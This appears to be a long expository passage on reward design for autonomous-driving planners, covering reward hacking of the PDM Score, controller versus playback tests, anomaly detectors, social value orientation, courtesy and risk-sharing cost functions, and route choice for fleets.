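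NoRD improved on all four measures. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct, and it can only choose from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving. Zhu and colleagues consider this restriction a possible explanation for the results but have not tested it. NoRD's 9-point gain in reported progress is easy to misread, because the car planned to drive slightly slower than before. A car that fails a gate earns no progress, and the share of scenes in which NoRD passed the gates rose from 82% to 92%. In the scenes it passed, progress was practically unchanged.

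### Flat and steep parts of the score

The comfort term hardly affects the score. Zhu and colleagues found 410 comfort failures in 291,504 evaluations of planners, or 0.14%. One of the term's six tests, for sideways acceleration, can never fail, because the simulated motion model always gives a value of zero. On a set of difficult scenes, human drivers and two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive typically reached no more than about a third of any limit, so they could have driven much less smoothly without lowering their comfort scores.

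Another reason is that the controller smooths the plan before the benchmark scores it. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but in the simulated drive it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing the positions in the newer DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 1 point.

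In such flat regions, very different plans receive the same reward, so the optimiser has no basis for choosing between them. DiffusionDrive's newer version considered 800 trajectories in each of 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of those scenes, more than one trajectory tied for the highest score, with about 147 in a typical tie. Some of the tied trajectories were smooth and others swerved repeatedly.

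Passengers would feel some of these differences. Zhu and colleagues also tested Plan-R1, a planner trained with a similar reward on nuPlan, this time measuring the simulated motion of the car itself. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 3 points and the average peak in forward jerk by 18% in traffic that replayed recordings, and by nearly 7 points and 24% in traffic that reacted. The share of drives that passed the comfort test barely changed, and the planned paths became steadier, so the effect on comfort was mixed.

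Elsewhere, a small change in the plan can change the score a lot. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled six plans per scene from several planners and found that always picking the highest-scoring one added 0.90 to 1.34 points. The five best earlier planners in their comparison were only 0.83 points apart. Much of the gain came from scenes in which a small shift decided whether the car passed a gate. For one planner, 42% of the gain came from 1.2% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other but scored at least 50 points apart. A car trained on such a reward can learn to drive in ways that only just pass a gate, where a small steering error would matter most.

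### A different controller

Testing one four-second plan can't show what happens when a car keeps replanning, as real cars do several times a second. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the planners in a simulator that gave them new camera images every half-second. They used 288 scenes selected because another planner had failed on them, and carried out the plans in two ways. In one, a controller tracked each plan through a simple model of the car's motion. In the other, called playback, the simulator set the car's position and speed to exactly those in the plan. The table shows the PDM Score before and after reinforcement learning.

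| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

After reinforcement learning, three of the four planners did better with the controller but much worse with playback. With playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and 111 after. With the controller, the number fell from 66 to 27. NoRD improved with both, as did TOAD, a method that searches for a higher-scoring plan during the drive without changing the trained network.

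Most of Qwen-Drive's plans slowed the car after the first half-second, but each new plan began by raising the speed above what the previous plan had set, which gives some idea of what went wrong. In an earlier set of playback runs, new plans raised the speed this way at every update in 196 scenes after reinforcement learning, compared with one scene before it. In one of the 196, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second within four seconds and left the road at a junction. Every plan looked reasonable by itself. Freezing the first plan and changing only how the simulator carried it out moved the score by half a point.

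The results with the controller are probably more realistic, because a real car has a controller and obeys physics. Zhu and colleagues say it is not a flaw in the benchmark if a controller makes a planner work well. They also caution that the runs lasted only four seconds, that other traffic did not react, and that they had not identified which part of the smoothing made the difference. Still, the reversal means that the gain comes from the planner and controller together, so a manufacturer that changes the controller, or fits the same planner to a heavier vehicle, would have to test again.

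A score on clean images also doesn't measure how well a planner drives when camera quality is poor. Fu and colleagues blurred and dimmed the images and measured how many points each planner lost. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive lost 1.4 points instead of 2.5, while the smaller ReCogDrive still lost about 2. NoRD, which did best in the other tests, became slightly more fragile, losing 1.9 points instead of 1.3.

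### Scoring the missing behaviour

The simplest response to a missing term is to add it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses an extended PDM Score with four more terms, and *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula with its weights:

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TL \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}$$

*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that $DDC$ penalises driving against traffic, $TL$ penalises running a red light, and $LK$ penalises spending too long away from the middle of the lane. $EC$, extended comfort, compares successive plans and is 0 if their accelerations or jerks differ too much. Suppose the car that earned 91.7 points had crossed into the oncoming lane and driven 3 metres there within a second. $DDC$ would be 0.5, because it only falls to 0 at 6 metres. With everything else in order, the extended score would be 0.5 × 15/16,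 or 46.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues rescored the planners' existing trajectories with this formula. The gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 4.2 to 1.9 points for the smaller ReCogDrive. The newer DiffusionDrive's lead over its predecessor fell from 2.9 points to 0.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

The full test also requires new plans from slightly altered starting positions. On this test, reinforcement learning made no statistically reliable difference to the overall score of either ReCogDrive planner or Qwen-Drive, while NoRD still gained 8 points. The ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive left the road less often and made more progress, but their successive plans agreed much less. Extended comfort, which measures this agreement, fell in the original scenes from 76 to 33 for the smaller ReCogDrive, from 77 to 20 for the larger one and from 81 to 34 for Qwen-Drive. Fu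 and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised the ordinary score and lowered extended comfort.

Training on the extended score can protect the behaviour it includes. When TOAD searched for plans that scored highly under the original formula, the driving-direction result of its top-scoring candidates fell from 0.94 to 0.91 in one round. A version that searched with the extended score slightly improved the driving-direction result of the plans it carried out. The two versions also differed in other settings, so the new term may not account for all of the change.

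A planner can still neglect a reward term that has a small weight. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner to imitate those of its own trajectories that earned a perfect score. On the original benchmark, the planner scored 94.6 and human drivers scored 94.8. It made more progress than the humans (92.9 against 87.5) but was slightly less comfortable. A perfect score requires the greatest possible progress, so the planner learned to press ahead. In two of the paper's illustrated scenes, it planned to overtake on the right where the recorded driver had stayed behind the car in front. Many passengers prefer a more defensive driving style than their own, so making more progress than a human driver is not clearly an improvement.

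Xing and colleagues trained a second version on the extended score. It again made more progress than human drivers, but it scored 76 on extended comfort, compared with 90 for humans. Extended comfort counts for only 2 of the 16 points in the average, while progress counts for 5. Comparisons between planners on this score also need care, because a correction to the scoring program alone raised the second version's result from 88.3 to 91.2.

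*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the comfort problem by adding a further penalty to the score for plans inconsistent with the previous one. Its planner, ZTRS, never saw what the human driver did in any training scene. It learned only from the extended score, choosing among 16,384 trajectories obtained by clustering recorded driving. ZTRS also achieved the best results at the time in HUGSIM, a separate simulator in which the car replans as it goes. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that it had not merely hacked the training score.

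That is encouraging, and like NoRD it suggests that a fixed set of natural trajectories may help. But the HUGSIM score combines route completion with collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and comfort, all of which resemble terms in the training reward. It has no term for lane keeping or driving direction. Testing in a separate simulator can show that a car depends on the details of its training simulator, but it can't show what the reward leaves out unless the score measures outcomes that the reward doesn't.

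### Keeping some measurements out of the reward

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers publish the separate measurements behind a score, in their original units. For comfort, developers would report the peak jerk of each drive as well as the share of drives that passed. Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting planned and actual motion separately. Before training on a score, they recommend testing it by changing one aspect of the driving and checking whether the score changes. The wrong-way pairs are a test of this kind and don't require a trained car.

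Developers have good reason to leave some measurements out of the reward. Lane keeping exposed a problem with ReCogDrive partly because nobody had trained the planner on it. If developers add lane keeping to the reward, the next planner will probably stay in its lane as the measure defines it, and the measure will reveal less about how the planner drives in general. Developers who add a term to the reward therefore need a new measurement for testing. For example, they could reward lane keeping by the half-metre rule and test it by asking passengers whether the car drifted.

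Developers can also hold back some scenes for testing. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained planners on Waymo's rater feedback score, which compares a planned trajectory with up to three alternatives that human raters have graded. They trained on 338 recorded sequences and kept 100 for testing. In one variant, the score on the training sequences kept rising to 8.16 while the score on the test sequences fell from a peak of 7.86. Lu and colleagues call this the standard sign of reward hacking, but it could equally be overfitting, since both sets were scored with the same formula and differed only in their scenes. Either way, a developer who watched only the training score would have kept training for too long.

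### Scoring more points along the way

The rater score has two weaknesses as a training reward. It checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a car can wander in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match among the raters' trajectories, so a car can learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. To remove these weaknesses from their training reward, Lu and colleagues scored the plan at every second from 1 to 5 and replaced the best match with a weighted average. The weights depend only on the raters' grades, which the car can't influence.

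They tested the two changes separately and together. With the original reward, the best score on the reserved scenes was 7.99. Adding more points in time left it almost unchanged at 7.97. Averaging over raters without the extra points raised it to 8.15, and the two changes together gave 8.13. Their final version, which spread the weights more evenly across the raters, reached 8.21.

On these numbers, only the averaging helped. But the researchers measured the results with Waymo's standard score, which still covers only 3 and 5 seconds. Even if the extra points had stopped the cars from wandering at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, the score could not have shown it. A better test would have compared how far the planned paths strayed at those times, with and without the extra points.

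### Staying close to a trusted policy

All these remedies require somebody to identify the missing behaviour, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose one in *Correlated Proxies* that does not. They start from a base policy that drives acceptably, such as a model of human driving. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. They define reward hacking as when training on such a proxy produces a policy that does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

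In the merge, average speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition, because among human-like drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. That link breaks when a car waits on the ramp indefinitely, which people hardly ever do. The agreement between two rewards therefore depends on whose driving is used to measure it. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the same proxy because they measured it on drives by policies in training.

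Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for spending its time in situations that are rare under the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu_0(s,a)$ the same share for the base policy. The difference between the two is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

Suppose human-like cars spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, and everything else counts as a single situation. Then $\chi^2$ is about 0.001 for a policy that spends 0.2% of its time there, and 9.8 for one that spends 10%. The penalty is proportional to the square root of $\chi^2$, so it is about 100 times as large for the second policy.

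The researchers proved that this kind of penalty limits the damage. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in average true reward per step, with later steps discounted, and let $\tilde g$ be its gain in average proxy reward. Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the two rewards have correlation $r$ under the base policy, then

$$g \ge \frac{\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

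If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the base policy on the true objective, even though nobody measured that objective during training. With a correlation of 0.8, the policy that spends 10% of its time on the ramp would have to raise the proxy by more than 1.9 standard deviations for this guarantee to hold, compared with 0.02 for the policy that spends 0.2% of its time there.

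Laidlaw and colleagues tried the method on the traffic task, where the true reward was negative total journey time. The base policy scored −2,280. Training on average speed without the penalty gave −57,380, about 25 times as bad. Adding the penalty improved the score to −1,150, close to the −930 they got by training directly on the true reward.

The researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the true reward, an advantage that a real designer lacks. Their theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation with the true reward, which a designer could only estimate, perhaps by asking people to rate a sample of ordinary drives. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to, and it discourages good behaviour that people rarely show, which could include some of the driving fleet operators use to smooth traffic.

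A simpler penalty, which compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation, did nearly as well in traffic at −1,290, but it did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Small differences in action can add up and take a policy into situations that the base policy never reaches. Something similar may have happened to Qwen-Drive. Its training reward included a term for staying close to the recorded human trajectory, but that term applied to one plan at a time. With playback, successive plans still took the car to speeds at which it left the road.

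### Detecting unusual policies

Developers can also compare a finished policy with a trusted one before putting it on the road. Pan and colleagues set this up as a detection task. They trained between 10 and 23 policies for each faulty reward, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. A detector with no access to the true reward then ran each policy and measured how much its actions differed from what the trusted policy would have done in the same situations.

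They judged each detector by how often it scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, where random guessing would give 50%. A detector that averaged the differences over the drive reached 89% for wrong weights at the bottleneck and 75% for the reward that measured speed only near the merge, but only 53% for the cars that stopped on the ramp. Another detector, which used the range between the largest and smallest difference, reached 71% on those cars but only 57% when the reward measured speed near the merge. On at least one task, each detector they tried did worse than chance or only slightly better.

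These detectors are simple first attempts, and the percentages are rough because there were few policies. Combining detectors might help, since they failed on different tasks. Pan and colleagues warn that if developers add a detector's output to the reward to teach the car to avoid unusual behaviour, the car would be optimising against the detector, which would need to be robust to that optimisation.

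Even a reliable detector would only measure how much a car's driving differs from the trusted policy. A car that had learned to merge more smoothly would also look unusual, so someone would still have to watch the drives and time every car, including those on the ramp.

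## Counting other road users in one vehicle's reward

Most of the rewards described so far include other road users only as obstacles to avoid. A car trained on such a reward can drive for years without a collision and still keep cutting in front of people, because it is rewarded for saving time but not penalized for making others brake.

### Planning through other drivers' reactions

Traditional planners predicted where each nearby car would go and kept out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the observation that other drivers also react to the autonomous car. They learned a reward function $R_H$ from human driving. Their car then chose its actions $u_R$ on the assumption that the human would respond with whatever actions $u_H$ were best under $R_H$:

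$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $x$ is the current situation and $R_R$ is the car's own reward. Suppose the car wants to move into a lane where another driver is coming up from behind, and letting that driver pass first would take four seconds. If the car predicts that the driver will hold a steady speed, merging ahead would cause a crash, so it waits. If it predicts that the driver will brake, merging ahead is safe and saves four seconds. The car predicts the braking, but $R_R$ does not include it, so the car would make the driver brake hard even to save one second.

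Sadigh and colleagues' simulated car merged behind a human driver when it treated the human as a moving obstacle, and ahead when it anticipated that the human would brake. It also blocked two lanes to make a driver use a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed the manoeuvres that influenced drivers, but the car can target a particular effect, such as a change of lane, as Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*.

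Human drivers influence each other in the same way when they nudge into a lane to open a gap. A car that never expects anyone to make room may wait a long time. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes cars that use this influence as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. But *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the drivers around it. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car deliberately slows down in front of a fast driver until that driver changes lane.

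The method is also only as safe as its model of the driver. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* that overconfidence in such a model can make a car aggressive and potentially dangerous. If each second saved is worth 1 point and a collision loses 950, saving four seconds is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 240 drivers fail to brake. If the model assumes that every driver brakes, the expected collision penalty is zero, so saving the four seconds appears worthwhile whatever the real failure rate.

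### A weight on the other driver's outcome

The most direct remedy is to add the other driver's reward to the car's own. Psychologists describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others with an angle called social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use it to define what a driver maximises:

$$U = r_{\text{self}} \cos\varphi + r_{\text{other}} \sin\varphi$$

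At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person. At 45° the driver is prosocial and gives both rewards equal weight, and at 90° only the other person's reward counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

Suppose that giving way costs the car 2 points and gains the other driver 3. The car gives way if

$$-2\cos\varphi + 3\sin\varphi > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } \tan\varphi > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

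which is true above about 34°. At 30° giving way scores −0.23, so the car goes first, and at 45° it scores 0.71. The weight on the other driver relative to the car's own reward is $\tan\varphi$, which grows unevenly. Moving from 30° to 40° raises it from 0.58 to 0.84, while moving from 70° to 80° roughly doubles it, from 2.7 to 5.7. A designer who offered the angle as a slider would find it very sensitive at the altruistic end.

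A car can consider other drivers without losing time. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (Bansal, 2018), 21 people drove in a simulation where they and an autonomous car had to move into each other's lanes. Of six settings for the car's selfishness, one that balanced the car's reward with the person's gave both shorter merging times.

### Estimating the angle from human driving

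Schwarting and colleagues also used the angle to predict what people would do. For each candidate angle, their software calculates the path a driver with that angle would take, then compares it with the driver's actual path. They tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101:

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.00 |
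| Drivers react to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Drivers react, with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Drivers react, with the angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full method reduced the error by 25%. Adding the angle to a model of egoistic drivers who react to each other reduced the error by about 20%. Merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane.

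In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked egoistic at two seconds. At five seconds, the driver dropped back to open a gap and looked more prosocial, then looked egoistic again once the other car was in. A person's concern for strangers is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate seems to describe the manoeuvre as much as the driver's character, although it can still be useful for prediction.

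*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes two further criticisms. A single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's outcome, including their own. The angle also implies that drivers weigh each other's whole reward, even though they rarely know where another car is going or how urgent its trip is.

Researchers still use the angle widely but define it in different ways. *SocialTraj* (2025) builds it into a model that predicts trajectories, and *Smart prediction-planning algorithm for connected and autonomous vehicle* (Rong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both prediction and planning. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates it moment by moment from rewards that are always positive, so the result lies between 0° and 90° and no driver can appear competitive. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*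 (2026), which models congestion at a bottleneck, replaces the other driver's reward with the marginal cost to all traffic. A setting of 30° in one system is therefore a poor guide to how considerate a car would be in another.

A designer also has to decide whether to copy the human estimate. A car that copied the merging drivers on Highway 101 would be rather competitive. Schwarting and colleagues see a case for this, because other drivers expect such behavior and can predict the car more easily, but they also suggest a prosocial angle for designers who want a cooperative car.

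### Penalties for inconvenience

A positive angle rewards the car for making others better off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, penalise it only for making them worse off. They argue that as optimisation improves, cars go from too cautious to too aggressive unless the cost function includes other people. Their cost function is

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big)$$

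where $C_H$ is the other driver's cost under the car's plan and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative case. The researchers tried three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as before.

The choice of alternative can decide whether the car gives way. In the example of giving way, if the alternative is a road without the autonomous car, the other driver loses 3 points when the car goes first. The penalty is then $3\lambda$, and the car gives way if $\lambda$ is above two thirds. A $\lambda$ of two thirds makes the same trade-off as an angle of 34°. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, the other driver would lose those 3 points anyway, so the penalty is 0 and the car never gives way, however large $\lambda$ is.

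Sun and colleagues saw this in a simulation where a person wanted to turn right into the car's path. The car went first when the alternative was carrying on as before, and gave way under the other two alternatives. A designer who picks the alternative therefore partly decides who has priority, a matter that traffic law governs at most junctions.

In simulated lane changes, a higher weight on the human driver's inconvenience made the autonomous car leave a larger gap, so the human driver braked less. In another test, an obstacle blocked the autonomous car's lane and a third car was following behind. With a high weight, the autonomous car backed up to keep the third car out of the human driver's way, because the formula counted only that driver's inconvenience. The researchers concede that this may not be practical on a real road.

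They also fitted cost functions to 100 human lane changes on Interstate 80 and tested them on 53 others. With the courtesy term, the simulated paths were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. So drivers probably give some weight to the inconvenience they cause others.

Designers without a model of other people's costs could penalise the braking itself, for example with

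$$w \max(0,\; b - 2)$$

where $b$ is the hardest braking of the car behind, in metres per second squared. With $w = 3$, forcing a driver to brake at 4 would lose 6 points, more than the four seconds that merging ahead saves. As with the earlier threshold for the car's own braking, the car could exploit this one by staying just below it.

### Following the surrounding traffic

Some of what people expect on the road is hard to write as anybody's cost. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, instead reward a car for doing what the cars around it are doing, provided those cars agree:

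$$R_c = R - \beta \sum_i \frac{d(\mu_i, \psi_i)}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\psi_i$ is one feature of the car's planned motion, such as its speed, and $d$ measures its distance from the average $\mu_i$ among nearby cars. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when those cars behave alike. Suppose the car plans to drive at 29 metres per second while the others average 32. If the variance of their speeds is 1, the penalty is $3\beta$. If it is 25, the penalty is $0.12\beta$, so the other cars' speeds have little effect on the plan.

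In simulation, the car swerved with the other cars around a stalled vehicle it couldn't detect, and moved aside for an ambulance although it had no rule for doing so. It also exceeded the speed limit because everyone else did, and took the wrong motorway exit because three cars ahead had taken it. The formula ignores why people behave as they do, so it treats agreement with them the same whether the reasons for it are good or bad.

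People who watched videos of these drives preferred the conforming car. In a follow-up study without the stalled vehicle, 83% would rather ride in it and 91% would rather share the road with it. The reported statistics imply only 12 participants, so these figures correspond to 10 and 11 people. The idea depends on the surrounding drivers making their own judgements, because agreement among cars that mostly copied each other would be weak evidence about the road ahead.

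### Sharing out the risk of a collision

A car that passes a cyclist divides risk between the cyclist, its passenger and oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put that division into the cost function. For each person $i$, the risk $R_i$ is again probability times harm, with the harm $H_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate harm from speeds, masses and the angle and area of impact, and leave out age and gender. Three of their terms measure the average risk, the inequality of risk and the worst possible harm among $n$ people:

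$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j| \qquad J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

The designer gives each term a weight, $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$, and adds them up. The worst-harm term ignores probability, so an exponent $\gamma$ of 1 or more reduces its influence. In this invented example, the risks are in millionths:

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
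| Risk to the passenger | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to an oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 7 | 4 |
| Average risk | 3 | 4 |
| Average difference in risk | 4 | 0 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The close pass has the lower average risk, but the wide pass distributes risk equally. The worst-harm term favours the close pass, because a head-on crash would be more severe than hitting the cyclist. If the designer uses only the first two terms and sets $w_B$ to 1, the car chooses the wide pass when $w_E$ exceeds one quarter.

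The equality weight $w_E$ needs an upper limit too. Suppose the car could drive in a way that exposed all three people to a risk of 7, the same as the cyclist's risk in the close pass. This option has no inequality, so its penalty is 7, while the penalty for the close pass is $3 + 4w_E$. If $w_E$ is above 1, the car would choose the equal-risk option, even though the close pass is safer for two people and no worse for the cyclist.

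Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may exceed it only if every available trajectory does, so a car that can safely stay behind the cyclist must not overtake dangerously to save time. They argue that a car designed to protect its own passengers shifts risk onto weaker road users. They tested the algorithm in 2,000 simulated scenarios, and in February 2023 their university in Munich was planning to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

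### Whether outcomes can capture a norm

All these formulas except the conformity term score outcomes, such as seconds lost or risk imposed. People on the road also follow norms, such as taking turns. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens to turn-taking when cars take over part of the driving. In the experiments, 300 people in 150 pairs drove small robot cars over the internet. Each pair's cars approached each other on a single-lane road ten times in a row. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each player's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank with time, and a crash reduced it to zero.

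Some pairs drove manually. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, one to let the other driver go ahead and one to say thank you. The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
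|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With automatic steering, people drove straight at each other and let the cars swerve. Shirado and colleagues penalized this for pairs with both systems, so that taking turns would have left them better off, yet those pairs rarely took turns. Changed incentives therefore don't explain the whole effect.

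Automatic steering reduced crashes and, among pairs with messages, raised average earnings from $0.558 to $0.654 a round. Players who had it earned more than even those who took turns in manual cars. A reward based only on travel time and collisions would therefore have been higher despite the loss of the norm.

Players were more satisfied with partners who gave way, regardless of how much the players earned, so turn-taking may be more than a means of avoiding crashes and delay. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds. Players did not give way significantly more often afterwards, although head-on crashes were possible again. A return summed only to the end of a drive omits any effect on how people drive later.

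The researchers also calculated social value orientation. The share of behaviour within 2.5° of pure self-interest rose from 13.6% with manual steering to 79.3% with automatic steering. Part of this increase comes from their scoring rule, which gave players no credit for a swerve that the car made for them. The turn-taking figures don't depend on that rule. However, the experiment used toy cars with no one inside, and each player met the same partner ten times, which rarely happens on a motorway.

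At 45°, the prosocial reward formula gives the same score whether two drivers take turns swerving or the same one always swerves. If a clear run is worth 10 points and swerving loses a driver 4 of them, the two drivers earn 16 points between them each round either way. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines social value orientation with a preference for fairness, in social dilemmas that do not involve driving. A similar term for cars could penalise the accumulated gap between the drivers' points, which after ten rounds is 40 if one always swerves and 0 if they alternate.

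For this to work, designers must include the relevant history in the reward function's input. That is impractical for strangers who meet once, but easier where cars from two merging lanes take turns, because the car only has to see which lane went last. A reward function can therefore represent some norms that depend on past behavior.

Norms also make it clear in advance who will go first. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* measures this clarity by the entropy of the predicted outcomes of an encounter:

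$$h = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$h$ is 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 bits when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Weighing outcomes can make an encounter less clear, because a car that gives way whenever the other driver gains more may stop even when it has priority. The cars in the Tartu simulation often gave way like this even without a reward for courtesy.

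### Exploiting a courteous car

People who take turns eventually stop giving way to someone who never reciprocates, but a car with a fixed angle keeps giving way, and others can learn this. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a self-interested car that finds out how altruistic another driver is, for example by nudging towards the next lane and watching the response. In one example, if the other driver gives way, they get −4 and the self-interested car gets 5. If they refuse, they get 1 and the car gets −2. The driver gives way if they put more than 5/12 of the weight on the car's reward and the rest on their own. After seeing this once, the self-interested car knows that it can push in every time.

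A human driver could do the same to a courteous autonomous car, and more easily if thousands of cars shared one setting. Schwarting and colleagues let the angle change with the situation, so designers could make the car less generous after it has given way. Courtesy penalties also offer some protection, because they don't reward a car for doing favours beyond the chosen alternative.

Pedestrians could also step out in front of a car because they know it will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues respond with a responsibility discount, which gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks the rules. If the discount $r_i$ is 0.5, a risk of 4 in a million to that person counts as 2 in a million. They keep $r_i$ below 1 so that nobody's safety stops counting. Their 2022 formula subtracts $\sum r_i R_i$ from the average risk without dividing it by $n$. Taken literally, with three people and a discount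 of 0.5, this would reward the car for increasing the rule-breaker's risk, so the discount also needs to be divided by $n$.

Even the corrected discount deters only people who know about it. It also gives less protection to a child who runs after a ball, unless the designers make an exception for age, which they excluded from the harm model.

Another common complaint is that considerate cars hold up traffic. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous car in 57% of crashes, often because it did something they didn't expect. Schwarting and colleagues blame conservative driving by cars that cannot tell what people will do. Better prediction should help, since a car that recognises when an oncoming driver is yielding can turn instead of waiting for an empty road. Hu and colleagues argue that always yielding is unreasonable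 where the merging roads have similar priority, and that a car that ignores other drivers' willingness to cooperate may never join dense traffic.

Courtesy can still cause delay if the reward counts only the person in front. In the example of giving way, the car loses 2 points and the other driver gains 3. If ten cars are waiting behind and each also loses 2, the losses total 22 points against a gain of 3, so a prosocial car that counted everyone affected would go first.

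## Choosing whose travel time a fleet minimises

Choosing a road affects more people than giving way at a junction does, because it changes the travel time of everyone else on the road, usually by a few seconds each. Most drivers ignore this effect. A fleet operator has to decide whether its cars will ignore it too, because the reward function must specify whether to count the fleet's travel time, other drivers' or both.

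### Twenty vehicles and two roads

Suppose 20 vehicles cross a town every morning. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for each vehicle on it. With 3 vehicles on the bridge it takes 13 minutes, so drivers on the ring road switch to it. They keep switching until the bridge carries 10 vehicles. Both roads then take 20 minutes, and nobody can save time by changing. This is the user equilibrium, which J. G. Wardrop described in 1952. (Strictly, 9 vehicles would also do, because a tenth would gain nothing by crossing. Wardrop's version avoids this by treating each driver as too small to affect the travel time.)

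At the user equilibrium the 20 drivers spend 400 minutes in total, as much as if the bridge did not exist. With $x$ vehicles on the bridge, the total is

$$T(x) = 20(20 - x) + x(10 + x) = 400 - 10x + x^2$$

Total travel time is lowest at the system optimum, $x = 5$, where it is 375 minutes. Five drivers take 15 minutes and the other fifteen take 20, so nobody is worse off than at the user equilibrium. But this split doesn't last if drivers choose for themselves, because a sixth driver can save 4 minutes by crossing the bridge, which adds a minute to each of the other five drivers' trips.

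### A fleet of four

Real drivers don't settle exactly at the user equilibrium. Suppose some of them dislike the bridge or misjudge it, so only 8 use it and it takes 18 minutes. Total travel time is then 384 minutes, less than the 400 at equilibrium, because the drivers' reluctance happens to bring the number using the bridge closer to the number that minimises the total.

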